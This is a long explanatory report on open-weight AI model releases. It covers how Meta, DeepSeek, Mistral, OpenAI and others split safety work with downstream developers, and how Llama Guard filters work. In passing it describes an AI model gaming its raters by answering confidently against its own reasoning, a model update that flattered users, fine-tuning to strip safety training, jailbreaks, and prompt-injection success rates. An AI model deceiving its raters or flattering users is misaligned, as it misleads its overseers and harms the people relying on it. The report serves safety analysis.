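# Open-weight developers and the view that aligning released models is a downstream responsibility

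## What is handed over when a model's weights are released?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek release such models, and in August 2025 OpenAI released two, its first open-weight language models since 2019. A common view is that keeping a released model from doing harm is mostly a job for downstream developers, the people who fine-tune, host or build products on a model that someone else released. On this view, the upstream developer trains the model, publishes it with some tools and advice, and leaves the rest to them. Whether this division of labour is sensible depends a good deal on what the upstream developer hands over at release.

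### Weights, training and access

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how strongly the simple calculating units in its network act on one another. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers by adjusting them slightly whenever the network's output misses its target. Anyone who has the finished file and suitable hardware has the working model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has had little training in how to behave. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding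 it for answers that people rate highly. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to prevent harm, for example by teaching the model to refuse a request for help with a weapon.

Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on new data, and it changes the weights. It is cheap compared with the initial training. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. Anyone who receives the released weights therefore gets the result of the expensive initial training and can redo the fine-tuning, which is where most of the safety training happened.

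A model is also only one part of a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content filters. Learned refusals are a model-level safeguard, so they are included when the weights are released. A filter that screens questions and answers is a system-level safeguard, and it works only if the person running the model chooses to run the filter too.

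Most people who use a closed model send text to the developer's servers, which compute a reply. The weights stay on those servers, even when a company lets customers fine-tune the model. An open-weight release gives the recipient a copy of the weights. A fully open-source release would also include the training data and training code, with no limits on use. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with a restrictive licence and with code for running the model but none for training it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that outsiders cannot rebuild a model from its weights alone. They also cannot look up what it was trained on, which matters if they are supposed to answer for its behaviour. The licence gives the developer little control over how the model is used. The paper cites allegations that Chinese military users adapted Meta's models although the terms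 forbade it.

### One model's path to its users

Take an invented model, Heron, from an invented company, Alder. Before release Alder holds every control there is. It picks the data, tests the model, retrains it when a test goes badly, and can cancel the launch. After it uploads the weights it can read forums and bug reports, publish a better version, and offer a filter for others to install. It cannot see a single conversation that takes place on someone else's hardware, and it cannot change or withdraw the copy that produced it. (If Alder also sells access to Heron on its own servers, it keeps its controls there, for those customers only.)

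A small firm downloads Heron and trains it further on veterinary records to make a derivative model, Heron-Vet. Short of repeating the pretraining, the firm can change the model's behaviour about as thoroughly as Alder could, and it may also change it in ways it doesn't intend. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change. The firm can test Heron-Vet and package a filter with it, but after publishing the model it can no longer track it, just as Alder could no longer track Heron.

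Both models sit on a hosting platform, a public library of models such as Hugging Face. The platform's control over a model depends on where the model runs, according to *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), which came out of a workshop that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, held with GitHub. If the platform runs Heron-Vet on its own machines, it can monitor and screen use and enforce its terms. If visitors download the files and run them on their own machines, it mostly can't do these things. The platform can still delist a model, make it harder to find or suspend the account that uploaded it. Such enforcement relies on logins, so it works better on uploaders than on downloaders.

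A start-up then builds an app for animal clinics on Heron-Vet and runs it on rented servers. The start-up has the best view of how the model is used, since every question and answer passes through its system. It writes the model's standing instructions, and it can use a guard model (a separate classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard) to check both questions and answers. It can also block a customer or switch the app off, though neither step affects other apps built on the same weights. But Srikumar and colleagues warn that safety measures fitted to one use take resources that smaller organisations may lack.

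The vet who opens the app sees only her own exchanges, and the most she can do about a bad answer is report it. Another user can skip the whole chain by downloading Heron and running it at home with no filter, in which case that user has all the controls and nobody else sees the exchanges.

In practice, steps in the chain repeat or run in parallel, and one company often fills several roles. The parties also differ in their incentives and in how much they know about each other's work. Srikumar and colleagues cite studies suggesting that some responsibilities can go unmet as a result.

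### Why nobody can recall a release

Alder or the platform can delete Heron from Alder's page, but the copies on other people's disks keep working without contact with either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on this point. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It would not have that option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

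Repairs run into the same limit. When a company fixes a hosted model, every user gets the new version with the next request. Alder could only publish a corrected Heron and hope that others adopt it. The veterinary firm would need to repeat its fine-tuning on the new weights, and the start-up would then need to swap models and test its app again. Both may have other priorities. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one of the main accident risks of open release: when many applications rest on a few base models, a flaw can spread to all of them, but a fix reaches only those who install it. The framework has some credibility here because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open-weight models itself. It also describes release as one-directional, since a developer can choose to open a closed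 model later but can't reverse that decision.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends withdrawing a model to slow its spread, and suggests that developers offer a safer replacement so that people stop using the old version sooner. This probably works on casual users, but it does little about someone who specifically wants the old version.

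In autumn 2025 US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, had invented accusations of sexual misconduct against her. Google replied that it had built Gemma for developers and researchers and never meant consumers to ask it factual questions, and it removed the model from AI Studio, its website for developers (Fortune, 2025). Developers could still reach Gemma through a programming interface (Android Authority, 2025). In a second letter, which her office published as *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Blackburn objected that the same weights were still running in hundreds of downstream applications and that more than 200 million people had downloaded them. These figures come from a party to the dispute, but she is right that removing Gemma from AI Studio did not stop copies running elsewhere.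 She also demanded that Google shut its models down until it could control them. Google could do that to Gemini, its flagship hosted model, but it has no way to shut down the copies of Gemma already on other people's machines.

The stakes of releasing weights rise as models become more capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months, depending on the skill. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described this lag as time to prepare for cyberattacks, because defenders with access to the strongest closed models can patch systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

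### Misuse, accident and misalignment

"Safety" covers several problems that call for different work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts them largely by where the bad intent lies. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the model to do harm. In an accident, which the paper calls a "mistake", the system causes harm without registering in any way that harm would follow. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. The paper uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include even a bias picked up in training.

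If Heron-Vet recommends a fatal dose of sedative, the cause could be misuse, an accident or misalignment. It is misuse if someone asked for a fatal dose in order to poison a neighbour's dog, and an accident if the fine-tuning data mixed up two units of weight. It is misalignment if reviewers during training gave high marks to confident answers and seldom checked the arithmetic, and the model came to answer confidently even where its own calculations pointed to a different dose. Misalignment is the hardest of the three to spot from the outside, because the answers look exactly like the ones the reviewers liked.

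Solving one of these problems can leave another untouched or make it worse. A system that does what its user wants will also help a poisoner. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although it holds that techniques without this side effect are possible in principle. Alignment also depends on whose intentions count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a tendency to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, and leaves open whether these belong to the developer, the user or society. While a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can mostly decide whose intentions it follows. After a release, Alder, the veterinary firm and the start-up may each intend something different.

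### Supervising work that people cannot check

Training from human ratings assumes that the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one, which is reasonable for a short letter. But if Heron writes 40,000 lines of code overnight, or a proof that only three specialists in the world could follow, the rater rewards whatever looks right. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap between system and supervisor widens, especially when the system works at machine speed, so their plan has AI systems do part of the supervising.

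Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of it. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described the difficulty as a scarcity of human attention, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. More staff would help with the first difficulty but might not help at all with the second. Here, scalable alignment research means the search for methods that would still work on systems whose outputs people cannot reliably check.

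Scalable oversight methods include debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges the arguments instead of the task itself. Recursive reward modelling uses successive levels of AI evaluators, with human judgement at the base. Process reward models score each step of reasoning rather than only the final answer. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of such techniques, the case for debate is still mainly theoretical, and the evidence for scoring steps comes mostly from mathematics and code, where a step is often plainly right or wrong. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. Yet frontier developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems internally, including in safety tests, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus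 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that people may struggle to verify the results.

### Three forms of the view, and three verdicts

The claim that safety is a downstream responsibility varies in strength. Hardly anyone disputes the weak form, that developers and deployers share responsibility. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) holds that responsibilities for open models should be spread over several actors, and the workshop reported by Srikumar and colleagues assigned them. Filtering the training data fell mainly to the original developer, measures for a particular use to fine-tuners and app makers, and penalizing rule violations to platforms and app makers.

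The middle form holds that safety belongs to the whole system, which the deployer designs. This view has some merit, because a frank answer about sedative doses is right in a veterinary app and wrong in a toy, and Alder cannot know which one Heron will end up in. Srikumar and colleagues agree that nobody can deal with safety thoroughly by scrutinising models alone, but they do not conclude that the original developer has no responsibility. According to Tse and colleagues, open release shifts the burden of managing risk downstream, to users and communities, but also pushes protective work back upstream, into pretraining, because anyone who holds the weights can switch off a filter that sits outside them. How much of the protection inside the weights survives retraining is contested.

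In its strong form, the view is that the developer owes no alignment work at all. Developers rarely say this outright, and most do some safety training before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that adversarial training, in which developers build inputs meant to make a model fail and then train it to handle them, is almost universal on state-of-the-art models, but that safeguards vary widely between developers. The strong form is more likely to be an unstated assumption, as when a developer trains its current models to refuse harmful requests but treats the supervision of much more capable ones as someone else's responsibility.

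That assumption can rest on any of three views of scalable alignment research. The first is that open release makes the research unnecessary, because when everyone has powerful AI, people and their systems can keep one another in check. The second is that it makes no sense to align a released model, because the next person can retrain it to do the opposite. The third is that the research still has to be done, but later or by someone else.

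## Who do open-weight developers say should make their models safe?

Most developers' documents come close to the middle form of the view, in which the upstream developer trains some protection into the model and whoever builds on it supplies the rest. Developers disagree about how much protection the model itself should have, and some offer no tools for the rest. Meta is a good starting point because it has written a great deal about this and has changed its practice since 2023.

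### Meta's guides for Llama

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with a Responsible Use Guide for companies building products on the model. That December, *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) introduced Meta's umbrella project for open safety tools. The first were CyberSec Eval, which tests whether a language model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks, and the guard model Llama Guard. Meta also repeated the Llama 2 guide's recommendation that developers filter all of the model's inputs and outputs under content guidelines "appropriate to the application". The advice is demanding, but it leaves developers to choose the guidelines.

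In *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development*, its announcement for the general public, Meta said it aimed to "build trust in the developers driving this new wave of innovation". By then people had downloaded Llama models more than 100 million times. Meta's first results with CyberSec Eval had also shown meaningful risks from models suggesting insecure code and complying with malicious requests. Meta released Llama Guard five months after Llama 2, so anyone who had already built on the model had to go back and add the filter.

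The Llama 3 edition of Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (April 2024) described the company's models as part of a broader system that "puts the developer in the driver seat", meaning the downstream developer. Meta held that these developers, who choose a use for the model, "are responsible for assessing risks associated with that use case". It also acknowledged that, although it was already layering safety measures in its own AI products, it was only "beginning to extend" this approach to its open models with Llama 3 and Llama Guard 2.

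Meta did some safety work on Llama 3 itself. It tried to exclude data from sources known to hold a lot of personal information about private individuals. It then trained the fine-tuned versions on examples of good behaviour and on human ratings, and had testers attack them repeatedly. But it also released pretrained versions without this fine-tuning, and recommended that anyone using them do their own tuning and add Llama Guard 2. Developers who chose the pretrained versions therefore took over more of the safety work.

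Meta gave downstream developers more duties when it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, because the models could do more. The new edition of Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) covers models that can call outside tools and work in eight languages. Developers who connect the model to a third party's service are responsible for the connection, and should write a clear policy for its use and check the service's security. Developers may also fine-tune the model for other languages, but they are then responsible for its safe use in those languages, because Meta did no safety tuning in them. This division seems reasonable, since Meta takes responsibility for what it tested, but it gives the least help to developers who serve speakers of the languages Meta left out.

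Meta shipped the reference version of the Llama 3.1 system with a default safety configuration, which developers could change. It offered Llama Guard 3, Prompt Guard (a filter for hostile instructions), and Code Shield (a filter for insecure code) for use with the model. Unlike advice to be careful, these defaults give some protection to a small firm that does nothing beyond starting from Meta's reference code, but a firm that downloads only the weights gets only the refusals the model learned in training.

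Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), published on the day of the release, describes Meta's own share of the safety work. The company post-trained the model in several rounds, using mostly synthetic examples, and hired outside experts to help attack it. For chemical and biological weapons, testers checked whether the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, would help a malicious person plan or carry out an attack beyond what was already possible with the internet. The cybersecurity tests included deceptive emails aimed at particular people and attacks that the model ran by itself. Meta reported no meaningful uplift in either area. The post gives no figures for these conclusions, so a downstream developer would have had to trust them or look for the numbers in the longer research paper.

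Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and renamed its handbook the *Developer Use Guide*. The guide keeps what Meta calls its system-level approach and comes with an updated Llama Guard. It adds advice on building agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps) and on models that reason at length before answering. Meta kept the same division of labour, though the systems that downstream developers had to make safe had become harder to supervise.

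### What Meta means by alignment

Meta's guides assign "model-level alignment" and "system-level alignment" to the downstream developer. This is a smaller transfer of responsibility than it sounds, because Meta uses "alignment" in a narrow sense. The developer writes a content policy that sets out what the product may and may not produce, and an output counts as aligned if it follows that policy.

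The guide gives the example of a user who asks how a Ponzi scheme works, under a policy against helping with scams. According to Meta, a refusal is "arguably the most aligned, least helpful option", and a full answer is the reverse. A stricter filter blocks more swindlers but also more people who want to protect themselves from scams. Meta thinks this trade-off is probably unavoidable and asks each developer to weigh alignment against helpfulness for its own audience.

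This wording is odd if alignment means pursuing the goals that a system's makers or users intend, because a model that refuses to explain fraud to a worried pensioner does what nobody wanted. It would be more natural to say that the filter sometimes blocks harmless text and sometimes lets harmful text through, and that somebody has to choose which mistake to prefer. A bank and a toy maker will choose differently, and Meta can't choose for them, so on this narrow question the case for leaving the decision downstream is good.

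This argument does not extend to scalable alignment research. A content policy doesn't help with code that nobody can properly check, because the reviewer can't tell whether the code contains anything the policy forbids. A start-up's knowledge of how it uses the model can settle questions about fraud or sedatives, but it can't settle this one. So a developer can consistently accept everything in Meta's guides about content policies and still think Meta has a duty to research how to supervise stronger systems. Much of the discussion of downstream alignment fails to distinguish content policies from this research.

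### Advice and legal terms

Some of what Meta asked of Llama developers was binding. The Llama 3.1 community licence includes an acceptable use policy that forbids, among other things, using the model for weapons, for operating critical infrastructure or for deliberate deception. The policy also requires anyone who builds on the model to tell users about known dangers of their system. Meta supplies the model "as is", with no warranty, and the licensee must indemnify Meta against third-party claims over the licensee's use. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released need separate permission.

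Meta can't see what happens on other people's machines, so these terms probably do more to establish who is liable after an accident than to prevent one. They give a company with lawyers a reason to take care, but do very little to deter someone who means harm and has anonymously downloaded a copy of the model from someone else.

In August 2026 Meta dropped even this for a new small model, Muse Glimmer. It released the model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what the model is used for. Developers had wanted this for years, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called it "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". But the change turns most of Meta's requirements into recommendations. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's model card (the document that describes a model to its users), rules out unlawful use and uses that the Apache licence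 prohibits, which adds almost nothing. The card also refers readers to a usage policy, but gives only the word "link" in brackets instead of an address.

### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters, and Meta built it to run agents on a home computer with no network connection. In the model card, Meta recommends deploying it inside a system with further guardrails, "not as an endpoint in itself." Meta also says developers should do their own safety testing and tuning for their application and languages, and should have a person confirm actions that an agent can't undo. If people under 18 may use the product, Meta holds the deployer responsible for assessing and reducing the risks to them.

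All of this would have fitted into the Llama guides. What has changed is how much Meta puts into the weights. Before release it trained Glimmer on examples of safe conduct for agents, such as staying within the permissions it has and resisting instructions hidden in a web page. It then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, with penalties for breaking policy and rewards for helping with legitimate requests. It also used synthetic data to teach the model to handle personal information sparingly. (Its ratings of the model for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control belong with the frontier frameworks.)

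The results suggest that this training matters but is not enough. Meta compared Glimmer with two open-weight models of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. Attacks through hidden instructions succeeded 28.4% of the time against Glimmer, 25.6% against Gemma and 40.3% against Qwen. In a test of whether an assistant passes on personal information where it shouldn't, the violation scores were 26.4 for Glimmer, 12.1 for Gemma and 53.4 for Qwen. (Gemma also scored lowest on the companion measure of coverage, 53.0 against 64.8 and 66.9, so its low violation score may come partly from sharing less of everything.) These are Meta's measurements of its own model and two rivals. Still, a downstream developer who picks Qwen over Gemma seems to start with a considerably bigger privacy problem, and that difference comes from choices the upstream developers made.

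Meta is right that Glimmer needs further guardrails, since more than a quarter of attacks get through. However, Meta writes that it evaluated systems in which safeguards filtered the prompts and responses, and it released no guard model with Glimmer. The released files contain the weights in several sizes, an image encoder and a small helper model that speeds up text generation. Developers can download Llama Guard separately, but someone who only follows the model card's instructions for starting Glimmer will run it with tools and no filter.

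Someone who runs Glimmer at home is the deployer, the host and the user at once. Advising that person to build in human confirmation amounts to telling them to watch what their own agent does. This is good advice, but there is no second party to share the responsibility, and the work that Meta describes as divided falls to one person.

Companies that host the model also pass responsibility to its users. NVIDIA (2026), which offers Glimmer through its own website, calls trustworthy AI a shared responsibility and makes users responsible for their inputs and the model's outputs. It also notes that a third party developed the model to its own requirements. Both statements are true, and a start-up that read them after Meta's card would learn from both companies that it must do its own testing.

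Two months later Meta released a far larger model, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that open weights carry their own considerations and that the model had "additional safety post-training for that reason". The strong form of the downstream view would predict less upstream work on a model that others will change anyway. The safety part of the announcement covers only what Meta did. Meta also returned to a licence of its own, with limited commercial terms.

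Meta kept a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, gave security and performance as the reasons. If security is a reason to withhold a strong model's weights, then Meta doesn't believe that downstream developers can handle every risk. Withholding Muse Wonder for security is slightly at odds with Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, linked from the Muse Spark Open announcement, where he names "balance of power as the foundation of safety".

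### DeepSeek's two sets of scores

DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0. The accompanying paper had no proper safety evaluation. *Nature* published a revised version in September 2025 that included one, added after comments from reviewers. The evaluation is unusually useful because DeepSeek gave some results for both the service it runs and the model that other people download.

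To make R1 safer, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe, trained a reward model on them, and used that model in the last stage of R1's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's own service adds an external risk control system. It flags suspicious conversations using a list of keywords, and a second language model then checks them against a set of safety rules so that the service can withdraw bad answers.

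DeepSeek tested R1 on six public safety benchmarks. The risk control system made a difference on only one, HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

| Model | HarmBench | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 with risk control | 89.3 | 95.0 |
| R1 alone | 35.0 | 85.9 |
| R1 alone, counting only the final answer | 58.0 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 72.7 | 92.2 |

The averages understate the gap on HarmBench because they include five benchmarks on which the filter made no difference. DeepSeek's own service scored 89.3 on HarmBench, while a firm that downloaded the weights and put them straight into an app was running a system that scored 35.0. R1's visible reasoning accounts for part of the shortfall, since the score rises to 58.0 if the app hides it. DeepSeek also attributed much of R1's weakness on HarmBench to requests involving intellectual property, such as demands for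 song lyrics, so a score of 35.0 doesn't mean that R1 helped with two thirds of requests about weapons.

DeepSeek described the safety of the model alone as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o, which fits the averages but is generous given its HarmBench result. All the models it tested gave many more unsafe answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, and DeepSeek pointed out that people who run open models locally lack its risk control. It warned that further fine-tuning could undo the protection inside the weights, and it recommended that developers who offer open models as a service adopt comparable controls. It published the instructions it gives the reviewing model, which helps them do so. But the licence doesn't require any of this, and DeepSeek published the advice eight months after it released the weights.

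### Mistral's change of approach

When the French company Mistral released Mistral 7B in September 2023, it said in the model card for the version trained to follow instructions that the model had no moderation mechanism. Mistral described this version as a quick demonstration that people could easily fine-tune the base model, and said it looked forward to working with the community on ways to make the model respect guardrails. This may be the closest that a well-known developer has come to stating the strong form of the view for a finished chat model, in which the developer releases something useful and leaves users and others to work out the limits.

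In the accompanying paper, from October 2023, Mistral went further and proposed a system prompt, a short standing instruction telling the model to answer with care and avoid harmful content. With this instruction, the model declined all 175 unsafe prompts in a test. The test was small and involved no determined attacker, and whoever runs the model can delete the instruction. Still, the instruction is easy to add and may be enough for a company that wants a polite chatbot and has no hostile users.

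In November 2024 Mistral began selling a moderation service, based on one of its smaller models, that sorts text into nine categories, including hate, violence, personal data, and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. Mistral said it considers system-level guardrails critical for protecting downstream deployments. It had earlier invited the community to find a solution, and now it offered one of its own. But Mistral runs the moderation model on its own servers, so a hospital that chose an open-weight model to keep its records in-house would have to send them out to be checked.

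### Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, Moonshot and xAI

Google released its Gemma family in February 2024 with a toolkit for responsible development, and added the ShieldGemma guard models that July. Gemma's original terms went further than Meta's advice by requiring anyone who passed on Gemma or a derivative model to include Google's use restrictions in an enforceable agreement, so that later recipients would be bound too. Google also reserved a right to restrict forbidden use "remotely or otherwise", although it can do this only on its own servers.

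OpenAI came to open release later, with gpt-oss in August 2025, and describes the risks most bluntly. It wrote in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. For that reason it did some safety work upstream. It filtered material on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers out of the training data, and before release it fine-tuned the model to be harmful to see how far an attacker might get. But it also told developers that they may need to add safeguards to match the protections on models OpenAI hosts. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guard models that apply a policy written by the developer.

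Alibaba released most of its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0 in 2025, and that September it added Qwen3Guard, a set of open guard models. These label content as safe, controversial or unsafe. Like Meta's "driver seat" approach, they leave a choice to the deployer, who can treat controversial content strictly or leniently.

Moonshot, another Chinese company, gave its Kimi K2 model some safety training before releasing it in July 2025, and published the results of automated attacks on it alongside those for DeepSeek and Qwen models. The model uses the MIT licence with one added condition, which protects Moonshot's brand. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name.

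xAI's first open release asked the most of those who came after. In March 2024 it published Grok-1 under Apache 2.0 as a raw checkpoint from pretraining, without fine-tuning for conversation or any other use. Whoever wanted a safe chatbot had to do all of the safety training. One can defend this: few people could run so large a model then, and researchers do want untouched base models. When xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025 it used a licence of its own with conditions on use.

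### How the positions compare

The table covers only three releases from Meta and one from each of the other developers, not everything the companies do.

| Developer and release | Safety training before release | Guard model supplied | Duties put on users | Safety results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Yes, in the fine-tuned versions | Llama Guard 3 and other filters | Binding use policy; assess the risks of each use, tool and added language | Yes |
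| Meta, Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Yes, including for agents | None among the files | Mostly advice: test, add guardrails, confirm irreversible actions | Yes, with two rivals for comparison |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Yes, with extra training because the weights are open | None in the announcement | Meta's own licence | Yes, in the model card |
| DeepSeek, R1 (January 2025) | Yes | No, but published review instructions | Advice to add comparable risk controls | Yes, with and without risk control |
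| Mistral, Mistral 7B (September 2023) | No moderation mechanism | Hosted service from November 2024 | None in the licence | One small test |
| Google, Gemma (2024) | Yes | ShieldGemma | Binding limits, which users must pass on | Yes |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (August 2025) | Yes, plus filtering of training data | gpt-oss-safeguard from October 2025 | Advice to add safeguards | Yes, including attacks by fine-tuning |
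| Alibaba, Qwen3 (2025) | Yes | Qwen3Guard from September 2025 | None specific to safety in the licence | Yes, for the guard models |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Yes | None with the release | Display the name in very large products | Yes, from automated attacks |
| xAI, Grok-1 (March 2024) | No fine-tuning | None with the release | None in the licence | None with the release |

In the table, a "yes" for safety training covers very different amounts of work and doesn't show how well the training holds up. A permissive licence doesn't indicate how much safety work the developer did, either. OpenAI and xAI both used Apache 2.0, OpenAI after a good deal of safety work and xAI after almost none. There is also no simple national pattern. DeepSeek published a more revealing comparison than most American developers did, and the Chinese companies differ among themselves about guard models.

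The timing of guard model releases also varies more than the documents indicate. Developers released guard models for Llama 2, gpt-oss and Qwen3 some months after the first weights. As with any late fix to an open-weight model, early adopters may never hear of them.

### The reasons, and an early reply

Developers most often argue that what a model should say depends on context, as with sedative doses, which suit a veterinary app but not a toy. *Responsible Use* (2023), a reply to the Llama 2 guide from the American think tank New America, accepts this argument. It gives the example of a chatbot for medical questions, which has to describe body parts, while one for a personnel department presumably should not.

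Meta adds that safety measures early in development can harm both a model's performance and its safety, so some risks are better left for later. New America gives the example of a team building a chatbot for comparing colleges that should never recommend violence. The team might try to strip all violent language out of the underlying model, but then the model could not recognize violence, so it could not follow a later instruction to reject violent questions. This argument is persuasive for everyday content, which a model has to recognize in order to filter. It is much weaker for detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen, which a college chatbot doesn't need, and OpenAI evidently thought so when it filtered the training data for gpt-oss.

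Open-weight developers also argue that people who build on their models should be able to customise safety measures. Meta reported hearing from developers that safety tools work best when they can adapt them, and it wanted them to be able to "customize the safety of their systems". This is probably true of the developers who write to Meta, but the access that lets a clinic loosen a filter for medical questions also lets someone else remove the filter.

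Open release also allows outside scrutiny. When Meta launched Muse Spark Open, it called open releases "part of how safety work advances across the field". New America likewise thinks that open models can benefit from a wider range of people examining and improving them. R1 gives this some support, since its most informative safety figures came out because journal reviewers asked questions. But once outsiders find a flaw, someone still has to retrain the model and persuade people to switch, and the developers say little in their documents about who that is.

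None of these reasons addresses whether downstream developers can follow the guides. New America raised this problem in November 2023, within four months of the Llama 2 release. It wrote that Meta was placing "a huge amount of trust on downstream developers", and that even those with the best intentions may struggle to imagine how people might abuse the product, try to abuse it themselves, and then prevent that abuse. It found Meta's guide frustratingly vague for a task of this size, with only one paragraph on choosing a use for the model. The April 2024 edition still gave only one paragraph of advice on that choice, and referred newcomers to principles from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and from NIST, the American standards agency.

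New America still thought Meta could leave this work to downstream developers if it gave them more specific help: "It is a lot to ask, but it is not too much". It suggested limiting what the college chatbot will discuss. If the chatbot answers only questions about colleges, its makers no longer have to worry about recipes for chlorine gas, and few enough possible abuses remain for an ordinary team to think about.

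That was sensible advice for the chatbots of 2023, and it still is for the veterinary app, but it fits an agent like Muse Glimmer less well. People want such a model because it can take on many kinds of task, use whatever tools it finds and recover from errors. A developer who narrowed it to one subject would give up most of the abilities they downloaded it for.

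## What do Llama Guard and similar tools do, and how well do they work?

Developers who can't narrow an agent to one subject depend more on the filters around it. The best-known open filter is Meta's Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to classify a conversation as "safe" or "unsafe" under a given policy.

### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

An app that uses Llama Guard sends it one block of text with four parts. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists them as an instruction naming whose messages to check (the user's or the model's), a numbered list of forbidden categories, the conversation so far, and the required answer format. Llama Guard replies "safe", or it replies "unsafe" and adds a second line with the codes of the violated categories, such as S1 for violent crimes. The app's own code has to block the message, log it or let it through.

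The app can check the user's question before the main model sees it, the main model's answer before the user sees it, or both. When it checks an answer, it includes the question, because an answer such as "about 20 milligrams" means little alone. Checking questions stops a bad request early, but it also gives the main model no chance to answer a risky question well. Meta reports in the Llama Guard 4 model card that, in some internal tests, checking questions reduced violations more than checking answers did, but also led to more refusals.

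The current list has 14 categories. Thirteen follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, and elections. Meta added one for attempts to abuse a code interpreter, a tool that lets a model run programs.

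This list is ordinary text, so a developer can change the policy by editing it. The start-up with the veterinary app would have to do this right away, because the default list forbids specialised medical advice, which is roughly what the app provides. It could delete that category or limit it to advice about people, and keep the violent crimes category, which includes cruelty to animals. It could also add a few examples of allowed and forbidden messages under each category. If none of this works well enough, it can fine-tune the guard on its own labelled messages.

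A developer can also use a score between 0 and 1 instead of the one-word verdict. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the score is the probability that the first token of the reply is "unsafe". The developer can then block messages that score above a chosen cut-off. For example, a message that scores 0.3 would get through with a cut-off of 0.5 but not with one of 0.2. A lower cut-off catches more violations but also blocks more harmless messages, so a toy maker might set it low and a crime-fiction site might set it high.

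### The first version

The first Llama Guard took little data and computing power. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) built it on the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters. They took opening questions from data that Anthropic had collected on harmlessness, had a Llama model write a mix of cooperative and refusing replies, and asked Meta's in-house testers to label each question and reply. The policy had only six categories at that point: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. The team trained the model on three quarters of the 13,997 labelled examples, for 500 steps on a single machine with eight graphics chips.

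Editing the policy works partly because of how the model was trained. In some training examples, the team removed the category the text violated from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe". This taught the model to judge text against whatever categories the list contains, instead of against a fixed idea of harm.

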